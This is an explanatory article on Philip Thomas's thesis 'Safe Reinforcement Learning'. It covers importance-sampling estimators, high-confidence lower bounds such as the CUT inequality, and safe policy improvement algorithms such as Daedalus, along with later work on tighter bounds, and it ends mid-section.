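# Philip Thomas's Thesis "Safe Reinforcement Learning" and the Seldonian Algorithms That Followed

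## Judging a new policy with data from an old one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns from experience how to make sequences of decisions, such as how much power to send to a robot's motor from moment to moment or how much of a drug to give a patient. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to decide. Philip S. Thomas's PhD thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, submitted to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in September 2015, deals with situations in which a policy is already in use and a learning algorithm proposes a replacement. Andrew Barto, co-author of the field's standard textbook, supervised the work. Thomas also published the main ideas that year in two companion papers with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* and *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. In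 2019, Thomas and five co-authors extended the approach to user-defined limits on behavior and named algorithms that keep within those limits "Seldonian".

The thesis poses two problems. The first, high-confidence off-policy evaluation, is to find a lower bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the performance of an untried policy, using only data from policies that have already run. The second, safe policy improvement, is to build an algorithm that searches for better policies and rarely proposes a bad one, where the user decides what counts as bad and how rarely a bad policy may be proposed. Both involve a simpler problem, which is estimating the new policy's average performance from records of the old one.

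Thomas explains the word "safe" using the example of treating a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already follow a policy, meaning that they choose each patient's treatment based on what they observe. An analysis of past cases might suggest a different policy. Thomas would call the switch safe only if there is a high-confidence guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the current one. A learning method is safe if, with high confidence, every change it makes to the policy is an improvement.

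Thomas uses "safe" narrowly. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the word to any learning that must maintain reasonable performance or respect safety constraints, during training or after deployment. Thomas's definition concerns average performance, so a new treatment policy can satisfy it and still do badly for a particular patient. Any flaw in the score that defines "good" also carries over to the definition.

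### Terms and assumptions

One run of the decision process is an episode, for example one patient's course of treatment. At each step the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a. The environment then moves from its current state s to another and pays out a numerical reward r. The full record of an episode is a trajectory, H. Its return, G(H), is a score between 0 and 1, usually the sum of the rewards rescaled to fit that range. A policy π gives the probability π(a|o) of each action for each observation, and its performance is the return it earns on average:

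ρ(π) = E[G(H) | H ~ π]

The policy that produced the data is the behavior policy, π_b, and the untried one is the evaluation policy, π_e.

Thomas modeled the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the agent may get only a partial or noisy view of the state. Most reinforcement learning methods make the stronger assumption that the agent sees the full state. Thomas was mainly interested in problems that roughly fit that assumption, but he did not want a guarantee to fail because a real problem had a hidden variable. This caution becomes a serious drawback when episodes are long.

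Three further assumptions matter for what follows: every episode ends within some fixed number of steps, L; the environment stays the same from one episode to the next; and the probabilities that the behavior policy gave to its actions are known. Software that picks advertisements at random can log these probabilities, but doctors don't record how likely they were to prescribe something else, so the thesis's leading example fits the last assumption rather badly.

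Thomas gives two cases where the last assumption fails. A robot may have worn down since the engineers collected their data, so that the same motor command now has a different effect. Or bacteria may have become resistant to a drug since the hospital recorded its cases, so that the old records make the drug look better than it now is. The model allows for change within an episode but not between episodes. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because past data can guide future decisions only if the future resembles the past. But it can be weaker than the one in the thesis. Thomas and co-authors later worked on environments that drift, for instance in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020).

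### Reweighting old trajectories

If π_e had produced the data, the average of the observed returns would estimate its performance. But the data come from π_b, which generates some trajectories more often than π_e would and others less often. Importance sampling, a statistical technique much older than the thesis, corrects for this by giving each trajectory a weight. Let p(h) be the probability of trajectory h under π_e and q(h) its probability under π_b. Multiplying and dividing by q(h) changes nothing, so

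ρ(π_e) = Σ p(h) G(h) = Σ q(h) × [p(h)/q(h)] × G(h)

The sum on the right is an average over trajectories drawn from π_b. Multiplying the return of an old trajectory by the importance weight p(h)/q(h) therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, meaning that it is correct on average. This requires π_b to give some probability to every action that π_e might take.

Nobody can compute p(h) or q(h) directly, because both depend on how the environment works. Written out, the probability of a trajectory under a policy π is

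Pr(h|π) = d(s₁) Ω(o₁|s₁) π(a₁|o₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) R(r₁|s₁,o₁,a₁,s₂) Ω(o₂|s₂) π(a₂|o₂) × …

Here d gives the probability of the starting state, Ω that of an observation, T that of a transition and R that of a reward. All four are unknown. But the policy enters only through the factors π(a|o), and everything else is identical in p(h) and q(h), so it cancels in the ratio. What remains is

w(h) = [π_e(a₁|o₁)/π_b(a₁|o₁)] × … × [π_e(a_L|o_L)/π_b(a_L|o_L)]

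Anyone who knows the two policies can compute this ratio without a model of the disease or the robot. The cancellation depends on the stationarity assumption. If the bacteria have changed, the T in p(h) differs from the T in q(h), and the two do not cancel.

In an example episode of two steps, the behavior policy gave probability 0.5 to each action it took, the evaluation policy would have given those actions 0.9 and 0.8, and the return was 0.7. The weight is (0.9/0.5) × (0.8/0.5) = 1.8 × 1.6 = 2.88, and the importance weighted return is 2.88 × 0.7 = 2.016. This is above 1, the highest performance a policy can have, so it makes sense only as one term in an average. If each step offers two actions, with the same probabilities in every episode, the other three possible trajectories have weights of 0.72, 0.32 and 0.08. All four trajectories are equally likely under the behavior policy and their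 weights average exactly 1, so large weights on some have to be balanced by small weights on others.

### Half a million walks across a grid

Thomas tested the method on a deliberately small problem. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 4×4 grid and moves up, down, left or right until it reaches the bottom right corner or 100 steps have passed. Most moves lose the agent 1 point. Entering one square near the start loses it 10, and reaching the goal earns it 10. Another square, on the bottom row, earns it 1 point on every entry, and an agent there can keep collecting points by moving down into the wall.

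The behavior policy moved at random and scored about −72 points on average, or about 0.836 after rescaling. The evaluation policy headed for the goal, mostly avoided the penalty, and scored about −2 points, or 0.900 after rescaling. Thomas generated 500,000 trajectories with the random policy and used them to estimate the evaluation policy's performance. The average weighted return was 0.900, correct to three decimal places.

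About 70% of the individual values behind that average were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261. An estimate from only a few trajectories will therefore usually be too low and occasionally far too high. An unbiased estimator can behave this way because its rare, large overestimates offset its frequent underestimates.

Still larger values were possible. The random policy gives each action a probability of 0.25, so a single step can multiply the weight by nearly 4, and 100 steps by nearly 4^100. Thomas computed an upper limit of 8.889×10^59 for a weighted return. This limit matters later because many theorems that turn an average into a confidence bound depend on the range of the values. A tighter calculation would not have helped much. A policy that went straight to the rewarding square and then chose "down" until time ran out would earn an excellent return, and the random policy could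 in principle produce the same trajectory, with a weight above 4^90.

In a further experiment, this possibility led to outright failure. Thomas compared five policies for the grid, numbered roughly from worst to best, and tried to evaluate policy 4 (performance about 0.97) with data from policy 3 (about 0.90). On the rewarding square, policy 3 chooses "down" with probability 0.340 and policy 4 with probability 0.993. About half the time, policy 4 goes straight to the rewarding square and then chooses "down" until the end. Policy 3 produces this trajectory with probability 1.4×10^-47, so it will practically never appear in policy 3's data. Yet the trajectory, whose return is about 0.98, accounts for slightly more than half of the estimator's expected value.

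In Thomas's run, the estimate stayed near zero, jumped when a trajectory appeared that was unusual for policy 3 but typical of policy 4, fell as ordinary trajectories brought the average down, and then jumped again. The estimator is still provably unbiased, but that has no practical use in this case.

Disagreement between the policies causes the trouble, and a nearly deterministic policy does no harm by itself. Policy 5 is a slightly more deterministic version of policy 4. Data from policy 4 worked well for evaluating it because policy 4 already often produces the trajectories that matter for policy 5.

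### Two new estimators

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole return by the weight of the whole trajectory. This is unnecessary because a reward at step 3 cannot depend on actions at step 50. In 2000, Doina Precup had proposed weighting each reward only by the action ratios up to its own step. This "per-decision" version worked very well on the grid, where its 500,000 values ran from about 0.800 to 1.601. But a negative reward with a huge weight could in theory push a value down to about −10^58. Thomas wanted lower bounds on performance, and the methods for computing them do badly when the smallest possible value is so far below the true average.

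Normalized per-decision importance sampling (NPDIS) fixes this. It subtracts the lowest possible reward from every reward so that none is negative, applies the per-step weights, and then adds back what it subtracted. The estimator stays unbiased and never falls below zero, but it loses much of the reduction in variance. On the grid, its values reached 60.494, nearly as high as those of ordinary importance sampling. When Thomas used random data to evaluate policy 2, the mean squared error of NPDIS was on average 72% of the ordinary method's. The difference was much larger when he evaluated policy 5 with data from policy 4, where rewards arrive throughout the episode and the ordinary method's error was 15 times that of NPDIS.

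Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling, CWPDIS, gives up unbiasedness to get stability. For each step t it estimates the average reward as

Σ (weight up to step t × reward at step t) / Σ (weight up to step t)

with both sums running over all trajectories. Ordinary importance sampling would divide by the number of trajectories instead. Because the denominator contains the weights, one enormous weight can no longer throw the result off the scale, and the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. The average weight tends to 1 as data accumulate, so the bias fades and the estimate converges on the right answer. An earlier weighted estimator of Precup's lacked this property. Thomas showed that when the two policies are identical it converges on the true performance divided by the episode length, at least with the rewards scaled in the simplest way.

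CWPDIS is biased toward the old policy's performance. With a single trajectory, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so CWPDIS returns the observed return, which is an estimate of the old policy's performance. In the failed comparison, its estimate started near policy 3's 0.90 and had moved little toward policy 4's 0.97 after 4 million trajectories. A user would see a steady, plausible number that describes the wrong policy. If the new policy is worse than the old one, the same bias makes it look better than it is, which is more dangerous than underestimating a better policy. Even so, CWPDIS usually had a much smaller error than the unbiased methods in Thomas's comparisons, and Thomas recommends it when the estimate doesn't need to be unbiased.

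The two estimators also differ when the old policy never takes some action that the new one would take. Trajectories with that action cannot occur in the data, so the importance sampling sum lacks their terms. Since returns are never negative, leaving out terms can only lower the total. Ordinary importance sampling and NPDIS therefore underestimate the new policy's value on average, which is tolerable for someone who wants a lower bound. Weighted estimators can overestimate it. In Thomas's counterexample, the new policy leads to two outcomes with equal probability, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, while the old policy always produces the outcome worth 1. The new policy's true value is 0.5, but the weighted estimate is 1 however much data there is.

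### The problem of long episodes

The most serious objection to these methods concerns the product of ratios. Thomas conceded in the conclusion of the thesis that the methods still could not handle problems with very long trajectories or very different policies. Jiang and Li (2015) observed in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of importance sampling easily grows exponentially with episode length, even when each reward has its own weight.

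*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) discusses a case that shows why this seems unreasonable. Suppose the old policy chooses actions uniformly at random and the new one is deterministic. With two actions per step, a trajectory of L steps from the old policy matches the new policy throughout with probability 1 in 2^L, which is about one in a thousand for 10 steps and one in 10^30 for 100. Importance sampling gives all other trajectories a weight of zero. Yet random data are varied, and a moderately large set ought to contain the information needed to judge any policy. Importance sampling cannot use that information because it relies on whole sequences that match.

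Jiang and Li's reply was to bring in a model. Fit one to part of the data, let it predict the rest of the return from each state, and use importance weights only to correct its errors. Working backward from the end of the episode, and leaving out discounting, the estimate from step t onward is

V̂(s_t) + [π_e(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t)] × (r_t + estimate from step t+1 − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

where V̂ is the model's prediction for the state under the new policy and Q̂ its prediction for the state together with the action taken. On average the weighted Q̂ equals V̂, so a bad model adds no bias provided that it comes from separate data. With a good model the term in parentheses is small, and large weights do less damage. Setting Q̂ to zero everywhere gives back per-decision importance sampling. This "doubly robust" estimator has a limit that Jiang and Li spelled out themselves. A perfect model removes only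 the variance that comes from the choice of actions. Randomness in rewards and transitions remains, still multiplied by squared weights. They also proved that in certain settings the estimator's variance already equals the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical minimum for unbiased estimators, so there a better formula would not help without further assumptions.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016) relied more on the model in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their estimator, MAGIC, blends a pure model prediction with a weighted form of the doubly robust estimate. It generally performed about as well as the better of the two, or better. It clearly beat both when hidden information made the model inaccurate for only part of each trajectory, because it could use the model for the rest.

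In 2018, Liu and colleagues replaced the product of hundreds of ratios with a single ratio. Their method weights each reward by how often the new policy visits the corresponding combination of state and action, divided by how often the old policy does. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), which builds on this method, states that it works only if the old data has some chance of containing every combination the new policy can reach. If the new policy often reaches combinations that the old one rarely visited, the weights are large again and the estimate is imprecise. The frequencies are also unknown, so the user has to estimate the ratio, and errors in it cause bias. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the ratio with a prediction of future rewards, so that the result is accurate if either the ratio or the prediction is.

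Methods that use state visit frequencies require the states to be observable, an assumption Thomas had declined to make. According to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), statistically efficient methods exist when the data include every state that carries long-term effects. Otherwise, the variance of generic methods, including doubly robust ones, still generally grows exponentially with the horizon. A hospital that records only some of what is wrong with its patients therefore still largely faces the difficulty that existed in 2015.

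Recent experiments support this. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested per-decision importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator on simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps. The estimates either shrank toward zero or varied wildly, even though the data were favorable, with 90% of the actions coming from the policy being evaluated. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) reports importance sampling values so large that they overflowed the computer's number format and became infinite.

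Some researchers have responded by evaluating only policies close to the one already in use, where the ratios stay near 1. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* belongs to this line of work. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) instead design the data-collecting policy so that the estimate varies less, sometimes less than if one ran the new policy itself and averaged its returns. This requires new trials, so it does not help someone who has only old records. Where a bad policy can kill, the data-collecting policy would itself have to pass a safety check before anyone used it.

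## Turning the estimate into a guaranteed lower bound

An estimate alone doesn't tell its user how far off it might be. High-confidence off-policy evaluation, or HCOPE, takes the old data D, the evaluation policy π_e and an error rate δ, such as 0.05, and computes a lower bound B(D) for which

Pr(ρ(π_e) ≥ B(D)) ≥ 1 − δ

Performance cannot be negative, so a method that always returned 0 would satisfy this. To be useful, the bound must also be high.

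The 95% in a 95% confidence lower bound describes the procedure that produces the bound. If many researchers each collected their own data and made the same calculation, in the long run at least 95% of them would get a number no higher than the policy's true performance. Thomas illustrates how easily people misread this guarantee with an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound and receives the number 0.8. The researcher should say that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, not that the policy's performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. The true performance and 0.8 are both fixed numbers, so the performance either is at least 0.8 or it isn't.

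### Why the standard inequalities fail

The calculation starts from the importance weighted returns X₁, …, X_n, one for each trajectory, whose mean is the new policy's performance. A concentration inequality is a theorem that limits how far the average of a sample, X̄, is likely to lie from the true mean. The best known is Hoeffding's. If all values lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

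ρ(π_e) ≥ X̄ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 500,000 values between 0 and 1, this formula subtracts less than 0.002 from the average. In the gridworld, though, b was 8.889×10^59, so it subtracts about 10^57. No feasible amount of data would fix this, because the subtracted term would fall below 1 only after about 10^120 trajectories.

Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance, V:

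ρ(π_e) ≥ X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

This bound divides the range by n instead of √n, which is a great improvement when b is large. For the gridworld, it still subtracts about 10^55 from the estimate.

Anderson's inequality, from 1969, does not depend on b. It uses the whole distribution of the sample, and in the version Thomas adopted it amounts to setting the largest values to zero before taking the average. The fraction set to zero is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), or about 0.43% for 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05. This lowers the bound only slightly with ordinary data, but a lot when a few large values make up most of the average. The inequality also requires all values to come from the same distribution, so it cannot be used to combine data from several behavior policies.

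### Capping the largest values

Thomas's own inequality relies on the fact that lowering some values can only lower their mean. Choose a threshold c and replace every X above c with c itself, so that Y = min(X, c). Any lower bound on the mean of the Y values is then also a lower bound on the mean of the X values. Since the Y values lie between 0 and c, the empirical Bernstein bound applies with c in place of b:

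ρ(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here Ȳ and V_Y are the average and variance of the capped values. Thomas calls this the collapsed upper tail (CUT) inequality. In the gridworld, with c = 10 and n = 400,000, the last term is about 0.0002. The variance term is at most about 0.012, because values between 0 and 10 that average no more than 0.9 cannot have a variance above roughly 8.2. The only other reduction in the bound is the amount that capping values above 10 removes from the average.

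A lower bound on the mean requires a limit on how low the values can go, but not on how high. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites a 1956 result of Bahadur and Savage, which implies that no useful bound on a mean exists without some restriction on the distribution. An extreme value with a tiny probability can shift the mean a long way without appearing in the sample. Importance weighted returns never fall below zero, so any huge values the sample misses can only mean that the policy is better than it looks. Thomas used NPDIS for the exact bounds, and its values are never negative either.

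The full theorem allows a different threshold for each trajectory and covers data from several behavior policies. It requires only that the mean of each X be no higher than the new policy's performance, so the bound becomes looser but still holds when the old policy never takes some action that the new one would take.

A high threshold c inflates the last term of the formula, while a low one cuts away much of the average. The best value changes with the amount of data. A user cannot try many thresholds on all the data and keep the highest bound, because the theorem holds only for a threshold fixed independently of the data in the formula. Thomas therefore sets aside a random fifth of the trajectories. For each possible c, the algorithm uses the mean and variance of this fifth to predict the bound that the other four-fifths would give. It picks the c with the highest prediction, then computes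 the actual bound from the other four-fifths alone. One-fifth is a rule of thumb, and Thomas calls the scheme ad hoc. Thomas and colleagues used one-twentieth in the companion paper.

That paper compared the inequalities on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain the speed to climb another. It used 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps each. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, although a weighted return could in theory exceed a billion.

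| Inequality | 95% lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| CUT | 0.154 |

The best threshold here was around 100. Anderson's result implies that the largest 0.43% of the values supplied about 70% of the average. In the thesis's gridworld experiments, Hoeffding's inequality and empirical Bernstein never produced a bound above zero. CUT was almost always the best exact method. Anderson's inequality sometimes beat it on small data sets, but both bounds were too low there to be of much use.

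Léon Bottou and colleagues had already published a similar method in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which they used to predict how changes to an advertising system would affect clicks. Thomas arrived at the idea independently and learned of their work only in mid-2015. Their method sets importance weights above a threshold to zero instead of lowering them to the threshold, and it uses the fifth-largest weight in the data as the threshold. They acknowledge in a footnote that the theory requires choosing the threshold before seeing the data, so their guarantee is only approximate. CUT still gave higher bounds in every gridworld experiment when Thomas used the same importance sampling estimator for both. He could not say how much of the improvement came from the better threshold and how much from capping values instead of discarding them.

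The method of Bottou and colleagues helps the user diagnose why an interval is wide, which CUT does not. Importance weights should average 1. If the average falls well short of 1 once the large weights are removed, the old data barely cover much of what the new policy would do. More data of the same kind will then help little, and the user should change how the system collects data. If the shortfall is small and the interval is still wide, the user just needs more data.

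### Approximate bounds

Thomas calls CUT an exact method, meaning that its error rate stays at or below δ as long as the assumptions hold. Exact methods tend to be far too conservative. Thomas ran a million trials at each of many sample sizes, using artificial data with a heavy upper tail, and the exact methods never made an error, although δ allowed a 5% error rate. Approximate methods are designed for an error rate close to δ but don't guarantee it, and they need much less data.

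Student's t-test is an approximate method that treats the sample average as if it followed a normal distribution. This becomes true as the sample grows, and statisticians often consider 30 observations enough. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) point out in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* that with importance weights, the distribution of the average can remain skewed well beyond 30 observations. In Thomas's experiments, the skew usually made the t-test's lower bound too low, which wastes data but is not dangerous.

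Another method, the bootstrap, resamples the original data with replacement to create 2,000 new data sets, computes the estimate for each, and derives the bound from the spread of the results. Thomas used a version that corrects for bias and skew and is common in medical research. On the artificial data, its error rate was slightly above 5%.

The bootstrap works with almost any estimator, including CWPDIS, which the exact inequalities cannot use because it does not give a separate unbiased value for each trajectory. The bootstrap with CWPDIS gave the tightest bounds in Thomas's experiments, but it shares the estimator's bias toward the old policy. When Thomas evaluated policy 3 of the gridworld (performance about 0.90) with data from policy 4 (about 0.97), the average bound from small data sets was higher than policy 3's true performance. The error rate stayed well above 5% until he used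 more data.

Thomas found this concerning but "not damning". The bounds rarely exceeded the old policy's performance, so they would not often lead anyone to conclude that the new policy was better. This defense works only if the user demands at least the old policy's performance. A user who would accept slightly worse performance, such as anything above 0.93 in this example, could approve policy 3 by mistake.

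### A test with advertising data

For the most realistic test, Thomas used an in-house tool at Adobe Research to train a simulator of visitors to a Fortune 20 company's website, using data from the site. The simulator describes each visitor by 10 features. At each of up to 10 visits, the policy chooses between two classes of advertisements, and the visitor either clicks or does not. Clicks are so rare that most trajectories contain none.

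Thomas generated 100,000 trajectories, 90% from a policy with a click-through rate of 0.00432 and the rest from random choice, which had a rate of 0.0027. From these data, CUT with NPDIS gave a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 for a new policy, about 3% above the main old policy's rate. CWPDIS predicted 0.00484. Thomas then ran the new policy in the simulator for 2 million trajectories and measured a rate of 0.004957, almost 15% above the main old policy's. The bound was high enough to justify the switch, though it guaranteed only a small part of the actual gain. The CWPDIS prediction was too low, which is the expected direction of its bias when the old policies are worse than the new one.

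Conditions were favorable because, with two actions and ten steps, a trajectory from the random policy has a weight of at most 2^10, or 1,024, compared with nearly 4^100 in the gridworld. A simulator also stays the same from one episode to the next, whereas real customers may change. Thomas and colleagues had run a similar test with another company's data and episodes of 20 steps, in which the new policy raised the click rate from about 0.38% to 0.43%. To establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, CUT needed 2 million trajectories, which a busy website can collect but a hospital cannot.

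A 95% bound doesn't show how bad the policy might be in the other 5% of cases. Thomas therefore also ran the calculation in reverse, choosing a level of performance and solving the CUT formula for δ to get the confidence that the new policy reaches at least that level. Repeating this for every level gives a curve. Thomas calls it a risk quantification plot, and it also shows the old policy's rate and the new policy's predicted rate. A manager can look up the confidence that the new policy is no worse than the old one, or that any loss stays within, say, 2%. Each point on the curve is valid by itself, but the guarantee does not cover all of them at once, so the manager should not search the curve for an attractive point and then quote its confidence. Researchers at Adobe were using these plots when Thomas finished the thesis.

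### Tighter bounds since 2015

Once the weighted returns are capped, any inequality for bounded values can replace empirical Bernstein, so HCOPE can benefit from better bounds on the mean of bounded values. Phan and colleagues proved a bound that is never looser than Anderson's or, at the usual confidence levels, Hoeffding's. It improves on Anderson's only when both ends of the range are known. Without a cap, importance weighted returns would gain almost nothing from this improvement, because an upper limit of 10^59 is practically the same as no limit.

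*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives the lower bound from a betting game. To test whether the mean could be m, it uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if the mean were m. If the gambler bets that the true mean is higher, an observation x multiplies the money by 1 + λ(x − m), where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing x. With fair odds, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ, so m can be ruled out if the gambler reaches that amount. The lower bound is the smallest m that is not ruled out. For example, with m = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, each observation of 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.2, so 17 of them turn 1 unit into more than 20, enough to reject 0.5 at δ = 0.05.

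In their simulations, these bounds were much tighter than Hoeffding's or the empirical Bernstein bound. They also remain valid if the user checks the result after every observation and stops at will, which the bounds in the thesis do not allow. A gambler who bets only that the mean is higher cannot go into debt as long as λ is at most 1/m, however large the observations get, so this kind of lower bound needs no upper limit on the observations. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applied betting to contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision per episode. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) extended the approach to importance weights without a common upper limit and to data-collecting policies that change over time. These problems are easier than the ones in the thesis because a single decision does not produce a long product of ratios.

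In 2005, the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a lower bound on the mean that worked very well in practice, but nobody could prove it valid until July 2026, when *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) did. The method adds a zero to the sample, averages the n + 1 values with random weights that sum to 1, and repeats the averaging many times with new weights. The lower bound is the value that a fraction δ of these averages fall below. With a single observation, this reduces to multiplying the observation by δ, so the weighted return of 2.016 from the earlier two-step example would give a bound of about 0.10. The bound suits HCOPE well because the proof assumes only that the values are independent and never negative. Importance weighted returns meet both conditions, even when they come from several behavior policies. The method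 also needs no threshold, so no data has to be set aside to choose one.

Later the same month, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* that Gaffke's interval was the shortest in all their simulations, and proved that for large samples it becomes as narrow as the usual interval based on the normal distribution. "Inadmissible" means that a slightly better test exists, but this has not yet led to a generally tighter interval. Their results on width are for values between 0 and 1, whereas importance weighted returns have much heavier tails. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends Gaffke's interval for data that take only a few known values.

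Other work changes the weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the capped bound and a 2024 method that smooths the weights logarithmically. The method's bounds hold for selecting a policy as well as evaluating one.

No inequality can make up for trajectories that are missing from the data. Policy 4 is so good because of its long runs on the rewarding square. If policy 3's data contain none of these runs, we can't tell from the data whether they end well or badly, so a valid bound has to stay low. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argued that the exact bound of 2015 needs too much data for fields such as robotics, and combined the bootstrap with a learned model of the environment. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also generates new trajectories for its bootstrap, and still describes high-confidence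 evaluation as relatively underdeveloped. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to compute confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. A model can predict the results of actions the old policy never tried, but if those predictions can't be checked against real data, the confidence interval is only as trustworthy as the model.

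## Returning a policy only when it is unlikely to be worse

HCOPE can check a proposed policy, but someone still has to propose one. The last part of Thomas's thesis automates this step. The algorithm takes the old data D, a baseline ρ₋ and an error rate δ, and returns either a policy or the message "No Solution Found". The user typically sets the baseline at the current policy's performance, or higher to demand a real gain. A policy is bad if its performance is below the baseline. Thomas calls an algorithm safe if

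Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋) < δ

Only the data are random here, so the probability refers to all the data sets that the old policies might have produced. (The formula has "less than δ", while the rest of the chapter uses "at most δ". The difference has no practical importance, but the example below needs "at most".)

An algorithm that always returns No Solution Found is safe. Thomas also describes one that returns No Solution Found with probability 1 − δ and a policy otherwise. It is safe too, because the probability that it returns a policy worse than the baseline is at most δ. But if the user sets the baseline above the performance of the best possible policy, every policy it returns is worse than the baseline.

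We therefore can't be 95% confident that a policy is good just because a safe algorithm returned it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a safe algorithm with δ = 0.05, and 60 of them receive a policy. We should expect at most about 50 of the 1,000 runs to return a bad policy, so about 50 of the 60 policies could be bad. The definition also doesn't require an algorithm to return good policies often, so Thomas had to measure that by experiment. The companion paper had called the method "high confidence policy improvement". Thomas renamed it "safe policy improvement" in the thesis because the old name wrongly implied that an improvement was guaranteed.

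### One candidate, one test

In preliminary experiments, Thomas tried the obvious algorithm, which searches all the data for the policy with the highest lower bound and returns it if that bound reaches the baseline. The error rates were much too high because of the multiple comparisons problem. A single bad policy passes a test at δ = 0.05 at most 5% of the time. If the algorithm tests two bad policies and returns whichever passes, the error rate can reach 10%. With 20 bad policies and independent tests, it can reach 64%. A search through thousands of policies is worse still, because it tends to select policies that look good by chance in that data set.

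Thomas's solution is to test only one policy, on data that had no part in choosing it:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy using the training set.
3. Run HCOPE on the candidate using the test set. Return the candidate if its lower bound is at least ρ₋, and otherwise return No Solution Found.

This is safe however step 2 picks the candidate, since a poor choice only makes the test more likely to fail. To be useful, though, the algorithm needs a candidate that will pass. The policy with the highest predicted performance may behave so differently from the old one that its importance weights vary widely and its bound comes out low. The algorithm therefore also predicts, for each policy, the bound that the test set will produce. For the CUT inequality, it puts the size of the test set into the formula in place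 of the size of the training set. For the bootstrap, it draws resamples as large as the test set. The search then maximizes this score:

- the policy's predicted performance, if its predicted bound is at least ρ₋;
- its predicted bound, if not.

The search can still overfit, meaning that it finds a policy that looks excellent in the training set and then fails the test. Thomas noticed that this happened often. A variant of the algorithm limits the damage by considering only mixtures of a new policy with the initial one, π₀:

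π_mix(a|o) = λ π(a|o) + (1 − λ) π₀(a|o)

If λ is 0.5 and π₀ takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small λ limits overfitting but also rules out many good policies. The algorithm chooses λ by k-fold cross-validation. It divides the training set into as many as 20 parts. For each candidate λ, it searches for the best mixture using all parts but one, scores the result on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. It then runs the final search using the λ with the best average score.

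### Repeated improvement with Daedalus

A website gains new data every day, so its owner may want to improve the policy repeatedly. Thomas's algorithm for this is Daedalus. It keeps a list of accepted policies, starting with only the initial one. In each round, it runs the listed policy with the highest predicted performance, divides the new trajectories between the training and test sets, and looks for a candidate policy. The candidate joins the list if it passes the safety test and has higher predicted performance than every policy already there. Daedalus then empties the test set so that the next test uses only new data.

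The error rate δ applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything about the whole run. Thomas also kept the baseline fixed at the initial policy's performance, so a later policy could be worse than the one it replaced and still count as good.

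Discarding the test data after one use is wasteful, so a second version, Daedalus2, keeps them and its test set grows with every round. But the test data can then influence which candidate they are later used to test. The result of the first test determines which policy runs next, that policy generates training data that help to select the second candidate, and the second candidate is then tested partly on the data from the first test. Thomas argued that this effect is small, because the test data influence later candidates only through whether a test was passed or failed, and he expected the conservativeness of the CUT inequality to more than make up for it. With CUT, the guarantee for each round stays strict until the first change of policy, because until then the initial policy generates all the data. All of Thomas's experiments with repeated improvement used Daedalus2, so they don't show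 how much data the strict version needs.

### How much data the methods needed

Thomas set δ to 0.05 and the baseline to the initial policy's performance. He compared an exact method (CUT with NPDIS) with an approximate one he calls "semi-safe" (the bootstrap with CWPDIS). Thomas simplified the gridworld, giving a reward of −1 for every move and allowing at most 10 steps per episode, because even ordinary learning algorithms had needed a surprising amount of data on the original.

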